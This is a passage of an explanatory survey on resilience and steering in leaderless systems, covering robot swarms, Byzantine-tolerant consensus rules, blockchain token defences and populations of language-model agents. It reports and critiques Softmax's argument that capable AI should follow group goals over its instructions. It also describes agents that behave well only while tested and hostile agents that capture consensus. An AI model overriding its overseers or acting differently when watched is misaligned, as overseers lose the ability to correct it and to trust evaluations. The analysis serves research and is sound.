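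Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that a larger swarm copes worse with a failed robot, even though it has more robots to spare. A swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N and moves at a speed proportional to 1/√N, so the time it takes to leave a failed robot behind is proportional to N. The 879 seconds for ten robots works out to about 88 seconds per robot.

With 40 robots, the swarm would need about 59 minutes. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, it has an 11.5 percent chance of failing during those 59 minutes, so about 4.6 of the 40 would fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assume a swarm can recover only if no more than 10 percent of its robots, in this case four, have failed. The swarm therefore has only about a 50 percent chance of continuing to work, compared with about 97 percent for ten robots.

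The exact figures are uncertain. The eight hours come from other kinds of robot, the 10 percent limit comes from tests with only ten robots, and the calculation treats every failure as the worst kind. With robots that last 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would be 90 percent reliable. But whatever the exact figures, failures become more frequent and recovery becomes slower as the swarm grows. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also calls for active measures to deal with partly failed robots, and proposes acting before a robot fails.

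Members can also obstruct agreement without being faulty. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) trained a ring of 50 cells to agree on whether more of them had started with a 1 or a 0, then made a block of 30 percent of the cells use a different code. Where the two codes met, cells on each side read votes from the other side as their opposite and received the remaining signals in the wrong channels. The ring took longer to agree, and the delay grew with the size of the ring. The remaining disagreement was concentrated around the border between the codes.

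The mismatch had almost no effect on a rule that Singh trained on rings with mixed codes, and the rule was more accurate overall. This is a promising defence, but training and testing used the same scrambled order of channels, so the result does not show that the cells could cope with a new code. Singh also did not test whether the training made the ring easier or harder to steer.

### Discarding extreme values

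In an averaging network, the standard defence is for each agent to ignore the most extreme values it receives. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, describe the usual rule, which protects against up to F misbehaving neighbours per agent:

1. Sort the values received from the neighbours.
2. Discard the F highest of those above the agent's own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
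3. Do the same with the F lowest of those below it.
4. Average the rest with the agent's own value.

Suppose five agents all receive one another's values, and F is 1. Four of them hold 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a hostile one always sends 100. All four discard the 100, so it has no effect on them. The agents at 5, 6 and 7 also discard the 4, and average 5, 6 and 7 to get 6. The agent at 4 has no lower value to discard, so it averages 4, 5, 6 and 7 to get 5.5.

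The hostile agent could still send a moderate value, such as 6.5, and nudge the result. If the network is suitable, the rule guarantees only that the ordinary agents agree on a number between their own lowest and highest starting values.

Many connections are not enough to make a network suitable. Suppose there are two groups of five agents, and each agent is connected to everyone else in its own group and to one partner in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. Each agent receives one value that differs from its own and, with F = 1, discards it, so its own value never changes. The groups never agree, even though no agent is hostile and splitting the network would require removing five agents.

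*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives a condition, (2F+1)-robustness, that rules this out. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. The five agents in the first example just meet this condition for F = 1. The smaller of any two groups has at most two members, so each member has at least three neighbours outside the group. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), some networks that are only 2F-robust fail, so the condition cannot be weakened in general. A long chain cannot meet the condition because its agents have at most two neighbours.

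*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) reduces the number of connections agents need by having them relay values over several steps. This suits robots that can communicate with only a few others, although the relayed values may arrive late.

This rule also makes the system harder to steer. If the agent that sends 100 is the designer's leader, the other four still discard its value. Usevitch and Panagou prove that steering a network to an arbitrary value under this rule takes at least F + 1 leaders. If there are only F and the ordinary agents all agree on a different value, they discard all the leaders' values and keep their own. An agent with F + 1 leaders among its neighbours always uses at least one leader's value.

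But if F + 1 leaders can steer the network, F + 1 hostile agents in the same positions can capture it. The filter makes steering and capture harder by the same amount, because the other agents do not know which of their neighbours are leaders.

Even F + 1 leaders may be too few, depending on where they are. Usevitch and Panagou's sufficient condition is that every group of non-leaders contains an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Applied to all the non-leaders at once, this means at least one of them must have 2F + 1 leaders as neighbours. For F = 1, a ring works if each agent receives values from the three agents before it and three leaders sit in a row. The agent after the leaders receives all three of their values, so it can discard one and still move towards the others, and it then helps to move the agents after it. The condition becomes slightly weaker if the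 designer can secure the leaders well enough to trust them completely.

Another defence is for each agent to give some permanent weight to its own starting value. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) finds that this works better than filtering in a sparse network where each agent has only three neighbours and two agents are hostile. The defence limits the error but prevents the agents from reaching full agreement.

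In the three-agent chain, suppose B and C each give a weight of 0.2 to their starting value of 0 and 0.8 to the usual average. With A stubborn at 12, B settles at 5.76 and C at 3.84 instead of 12. An attacker or a leader can therefore pull them only part of the way. The designer could lower the weight on starting values before steering the network, but that would require reaching every agent, which steering through a few members was meant to avoid.

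### Making false reports expensive

Filtering stops individual extreme values, but a hostile robot can keep sending them indefinitely. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, designed a system in which robots that send bad values lose the ability to send any. A Byzantine robot is one whose behaviour differs from what its designer intended, through a fault or an attack. They used up to 24 real robots, which could communicate only within ten centimetres, to estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white. The correct answer was 25 percent.

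The robots keep a shared record on a blockchain, a database that each robot copies and that changes only when a majority agrees. A program stored there, called a smart contract, handles their reports:

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to report its estimate.
2. When the contract has as many reports as there are robots, it discards those more than 20 percentage points from the swarm's current estimate. The first round has no current estimate, so it keeps them all.
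3. The average of the remaining reports becomes the new estimate.
4. Robots with accepted reports get their 40 tokens back and share the tokens of those whose reports the contract discarded.

If 13 of 16 reports pass, for example, the three losers forfeit a total of 120 tokens, and each of the 13 winners gains about 9. All robots also receive a basic income of 20 tokens at a time so that they can start reporting, but these payments become less frequent over time.

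When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0 percent, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, though the swarm took longer to agree than it did without faulty robots. A plain average would have been off by about nine points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points.

The 20-point limit can let false reports through. If 15 robots report 25 percent and nine report 0, the first average is only about 16 percent, so the contract would accept another report of 0. Presumably the variation in early reports soon pushes the estimate above 20 percent, after which the contract discards the zeros. A cleverer attacker could exploit the limit by having the nine robots report 6 percent, which would lower the average to about 18 percent and earn them tokens. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter robots could get around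 their contract, and that no known method of this kind withstands a hostile majority.

This defence also makes it harder to steer the swarm through a few well-informed members. Suppose someone changes the floor to 60 percent white, and a few robots measure it afresh before the others. Their reports are correct but too far from the current estimate, so these robots lose their tokens. The experiments used only floors that stayed the same, and Strobel and colleagues suggest that a changing environment would need a contract that drops old reports. Even on an unchanging floor, two honest robots that reported inaccurate estimates early on earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of a ten-hour simulation.

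However, the designer can also steer the whole swarm by deploying a new contract, without reprogramming each robot. This returns control to whoever can change the contract, and it introduces delays because the record adds a new block at most every 15 seconds.

A system can be easy for its designer to steer but hard for others to capture only if its members can recognise a legitimate signal. That signal has to be difficult to copy, unlike the cockroaches' scent. In Stovold's gecko, a hostile cell cannot forge the original signal because no cell can write to the input that carries it. But the cell that receives the signal has to pass it on through ordinary channels, where a hostile neighbour might be able to imitate it.

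## Applying the findings to populations of AI agents

The parts of a leaderless system can also be AI agents, meaning language models that read messages, reason about them and decide what to do next. These agents are far more capable than the cells of an automaton, so some of the earlier results may not apply to them.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

It can be hard to tell whether a team of agents has a coordinator. One agent may openly give orders to the rest, but a leader can also emerge in a team that started without one, as happened in some runs of *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which each agent holds part of the information. A team of equals may also depend on a program that decides who talks to whom, keeps the score or breaks ties. One check is to remove each agent and each supporting program in turn and see whether the rest can carry on.

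The company Softmax runs live game leagues, described in its *Train, eval, test, repeat*, in which people and their coding agents compete in ranked matches. No agent is in charge of the others, but a central system schedules the matches and keeps the standings. The experiments below are research simulations, so they don't show how common leaderless teams are in commercial use.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) compares the two arrangements in a simulated game in which teams of language models defend a perimeter against intruders. The researchers dropped messages, limited the radio range and falsified reports. A team with a commander suffered most from a degraded network, and a team that decided by consensus suffered least. Both cheap and near-frontier models mistook drones disguised as birds for real birds unless the prompt warned them about disguises, and consensus does not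 protect a team against a mistake that every member makes.

### How a population settles on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. At each step, two randomly picked agents out of 24 each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five games. Its instructions do not mention a population, and it gets no reward for agreement across the group.

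Populations of all four models tested still settled on a single letter, as did populations of 200 agents and populations with 26 letters to choose from. In one measurement of early play with two letters, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all the letters are equally good. To find out why, the researchers studied a game with only the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By its third game, it chose M about 56 percent of the time.

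The preference appears in how agents respond to failure. An agent that plays Q and meets M, then plays M and meets Q, fails both times and goes back to Q 45 percent of the time. An agent that fails first with M and then with Q goes back to M 85 percent of the time. Without a preference, the two figures would be the same. Once M is slightly more common, agents that play it succeed more often, and its lead grows.

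Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even if its members are not, but the members are unbiased only when their memories are empty. Each agent's local rule already includes the preference, which appears only once the agent has some history, so a designer could find it by testing one agent with many different memories.

### Overturning a convention

The researchers then gave every agent a memory filled with one letter and introduced a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The minority had to reach a critical size to convert the whole population, and below that size the population stayed mixed. In an averaging network, by contrast, a single committed agent eventually converts all the others.

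The share of committed agents needed to replace a convention ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent for Llama 2. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 percent. Replacing the letter that a model favours took a larger share of committed agents than replacing the other one. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without any committed agents.

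An overturned convention should stay overturned after the minority leaves if the new letter is stable. Once every agent has seen only the new letter for five games, their memories are the same as if the population had originally chosen that letter. The tailless lizard, by contrast, regrew its tail when the steering signal stopped.

Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may have recognised a coordination game from their training data and reproduced the known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked identified the game as one against a single opponent. The best strategy in such a game is to keep the first letter that works. If all agents did this rigidly, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. A population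 reproducing the known outcome would also not give up its convention to a minority.

The reply is convincing about outcomes for the whole population but less so about each agent's behaviour, since training data could still explain why agents repeat what worked. The results may therefore not extend to tasks that look less like a textbook game.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models respond to every possible memory in a game with two words. (This is Ariel Flint Ashery, not the Alex Flint who defined optimizing systems.) The team used the measured response probabilities to simulate populations too large to run with the models, and checked that the simulations closely matched direct runs.

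In an unlimited population, the share of agents with memory k changes as follows:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is that share, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the sum counts those that arrive at it. The equation is deterministic, so each starting mix has one outcome. Since all agents start with an empty memory, a very large population always begins in the same basin and ends with the same word. In a small group, a few matches can by chance move the group into the other basin.

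For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose with group size, from 63 percent to 72, 98 and then 100 percent. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favour "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models made nearly the same first choices. Testing one agent or a small group can therefore lead to wrong predictions about a large group, just as testing small grids can lead to wrong predictions about how long an automaton keeps a stored bit.

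These were uniform populations of models that were no longer new by late 2026. Mixed populations and stronger models may well behave differently.

### Agreeing on something harder than a name

In the naming game, agents can settle on any letter, and no agent has to decide that the group has finished. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to agree on a number. Every agent could communicate with every other, and none had a stake in which number they chose. Agreement was unreliable even without hostile agents, and became less reliable as groups grew. Adding a few hostile agents made it worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions rather than agreement on a corrupted value. A defence that only filters out extreme values would not prevent these failures, because the group also has to finish.

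Combining information is harder still. In one *Silo-Bench* task, 100 agents had to compute a checksum, a number that depends on every agent's data. They submitted 12 different answers, although 86 agents agreed on one. In another case, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. The agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to turn them into a correct result. Copying a neighbour works in the naming game because the only goal is agreement, but in a checksum task it spreads wrong answers as easily as right ones. One group of ten agents succeeded after each had checked its understanding with two neighbours, which required more messages.

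Agents can do better at dividing up work. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents sometimes wanted the same goal and had to settle who got it without negotiating, with a random draw as a fallback. Five of seven models agreed in the first round in more than 90 percent of conflicts, and one of them, Gemma 4 12B, did so in 99 percent.

Agreeing on who gets a goal does not guarantee an efficient team. With the best possible assignment, the last agent finished after 13.17 steps on average, compared with 16.11 for a greedy method that used no language model. Every language model was 0.28 to 2.76 steps faster than a fixed rule that favoured the lowest-numbered agent, but the two Llama models still did worse than the greedy method.

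### Organic alignment

Softmax wants to use leaderless cooperation to align AI, which means giving AI systems goals compatible with people's. According to Deep Tech Week's *Softmax*, Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, and the engineer David Bloomin co-founded the company in 2025. In its approach, which it calls organic alignment, agents that depend on one another learn to treat the flourishing of the whole group as a shared goal.

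Softmax's *Align to flourish* takes the body as its model for alignment, arguing that liver cells and muscle cells do very different things from day to day but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy. It contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, and the smarter the AI is, the more often it will know better than its instructions. Hierarchical alignment would then work best for weak AI and fail for strong AI, whereas an agent that keeps learning how to fit into a group should get better at it as it becomes more capable.

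Softmax plans to train small groups of agents in simple game worlds. If the agents in a group learn to act as one, the group becomes a larger agent and a member of a larger group. The company hopes to repeat this until the agents can enter into organic alignment with people.

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), one of the company's essays, explains why the company thinks ordinary training is insufficient. It discusses a poll in which everyone secretly presses a red or blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live, so pressing red is always safe for the individual. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned for longer more often chose red. Agarwal accepts that this evidence is inconclusive, since small changes in wording can change the answers. He proposes training agents in social settings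 where bargaining, reputation and trust have real consequences, much as models learned to program better once they could run their code.

Shear has said that, to stereotype, hierarchical alignment fails like a coup, in which a subordinate seizes control from those at the top, and organic alignment fails like a cancer, in which one part grows at the expense of the rest. Shear counts an AI that tries to take over everything as an example of the latter. Shear also accepts that every agent must keep aligning itself, that each step can go wrong, and that the group needs something like an immune system.

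By November 2026, Softmax described itself as an independent research lab, and its website centred on the game leagues. It has also released CoGames, an open-source package whose first game has teams compete for territory, with roles such as miner and scout. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists mainly essays about the idea, including two from October 2026 by Bloomin and Shear on trust and on the field of AI alignment. The central claim is that agents which learn to cooperate in small groups will stay cooperative as they become more capable. This still needs an experimental test, and a high rank in a league would not provide one, because a player can climb by beating others.

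### Objections to organic alignment

Shear argues that agents inside a shared basin of attraction stay aligned more easily as they become smarter. But the basin may shrink if corruption speeds up more than repair does. Suppose each corrupted agent corrupts another every two hours, and the healthy agents can repair up to ten an hour. With 15 corrupted agents, 7.5 new ones appear each hour and the group recovers, but with 25, 12.5 appear and the corruption spreads. The edge of the basin is at 20 corrupted agents. If corruption becomes twice as fast, the edge falls to 10, and if repair also becomes twice as fast, it returns to 20. Greater intelligence therefore makes the group safer only if it helps repair more than it helps corruption.

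Another objection is that cells cooperate for evolutionary reasons that don't apply to AI agents. Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A muscle cell's genes reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm. A line of cells that harms the body by multiplying normally dies with it, and over hundreds of millions of years selection has favoured bodies that keep such cells in check, although they don't always prevent cancer.

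Copies of one language model are even more alike than cells, since they share all their parameters. But two copies that work for rival companies can have opposite goals, so similarity alone is not enough for cooperation. Training could imitate selection by rewarding teams rather than individuals, as competition between teams in CoGames might. This could produce agents that cooperate within their team and fight everyone else, just as a body's cells cooperate with one another and kill most intruders. Under Softmax's plan, people join only after the agents have formed large groups, and it is unclear why these groups would accept people as members.

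The argument from evolution also does not show that central control works worse. Evolution often produced cooperation among parts, but it cannot design from the top down. Softmax is right that obedience is dangerous when the instructions are bad, but an agent free to overrule bad instructions can also overrule good ones. Agarwal concedes much of this, writing that nature has also produced cancers and arms races, and that many agents could settle into group dynamics that are harder to steer.

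### Parts that can model the whole

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes individual cells as having tiny goals, such as keeping their own chemistry stable, while a group of cells can work towards restoring a whole limb, a goal that its members could not grasp. Unlike a cell, an AI agent can read a description of the group's goal and estimate how close the group is to reaching it.

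Monkeys have this ability too. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises Jessica Flack's work on them. Each monkey sees only some of the group's fights and signals submission to those it considers dominant. Together, these signals give the group a better ranking than any one monkey could work out. If the ranking shows that a few monkeys are clearly dominant, they can break up other monkeys' fights with little risk. Parts that model the whole can therefore help police it, which is roughly the immune system Shear wants.

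Some limits on local rules weaken for AI agents. For example, a line of agents could stay half black and half white, because agents with enough memory can keep track of their positions. But the information still has to reach them. The agent that had heard from 28 of 100 others could not have worked out a checksum of all their data, however well it reasoned. Identical agents also still need randomness or a seed before they can act differently from one another.

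Tests of retention and repair lose more of their value when applied to AI agents. A cellular automaton that grows a lizard pattern responds to a disc of erased cells the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an agent that recognises a test could restore the target while being tested and abandon it later. Such tests still reveal accidental weaknesses, but passing them is weaker evidence that the system will keep its target in actual use.

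Tipping points may also shift. The agents in the naming game reacted to their last few games and did not know that a population existed, so they were more like cells than many real agents would be. In the button poll, an agent that wants everyone to live should vote with the majority it expects. A believable public announcement could therefore switch the whole population at once, without a committed minority. This would make steering easy for the designer and for anyone who could forge the announcement.

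### Parts with goals of their own

Deployed AI agents may work for different people or have picked up goals in training that nobody intended, whereas the cells of an automaton have no goals and the naming-game agents had no reason to prefer one letter over another. Softmax accepts that agents start out unaligned by default, because there are so many goals they could have.

Difference rewards are still an example of a well-aligned incentive, but they work only if the designer controls what the agents learn from. An agent that already has another goal may accept a lower reward. Fines for false reports have the same limit, since an attacker who gains enough elsewhere can pay them.

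Defences that do not depend on an agent's motives hold up better. Discarding extreme values, for example, works against a saboteur as well as against a broken sensor. But copies of one model can all go wrong together, as the disguised drones showed, and then there may be too many bad values to discard. Using different models might help if they do not make the same mistakes. The naming-game results are of little use on this question, because every population consisted of copies of a single model with the same incentives.

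### Targets that nobody can draw

A designer cannot specify "the flourishing of the group" with a picture, so they have to rely on scores or demonstrations, both of which have loopholes. The designer also cannot prove that the group will converge until someone can say which of its states are legitimate.

The difference between the intended, specified and held target matters even more in populations of AI agents. A designer who cannot describe the whole intended target can often describe particular outcomes to rule out, such as a group that hides information from its users. The designer can then disturb the group and check whether it ends up in one of those outcomes. Researchers used this approach in the naming game, where they could detect a bias towards one letter without having chosen a letter themselves.

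Agarwal adds that the target should keep changing along with the people and institutions around the AI, because people's values change and an AI that held to the preferences of 2026 would eventually serve them badly. In that case, retention in the strict sense would be a fault. But a group that is free to change its target can also drift. The Llama 3.1 populations switched from one letter to another without any outside pressure, which did not matter because either letter was fine. If the letters had been rules about how to treat people, someone would have needed a standard from outside the group to tell whether the change was an improvement.
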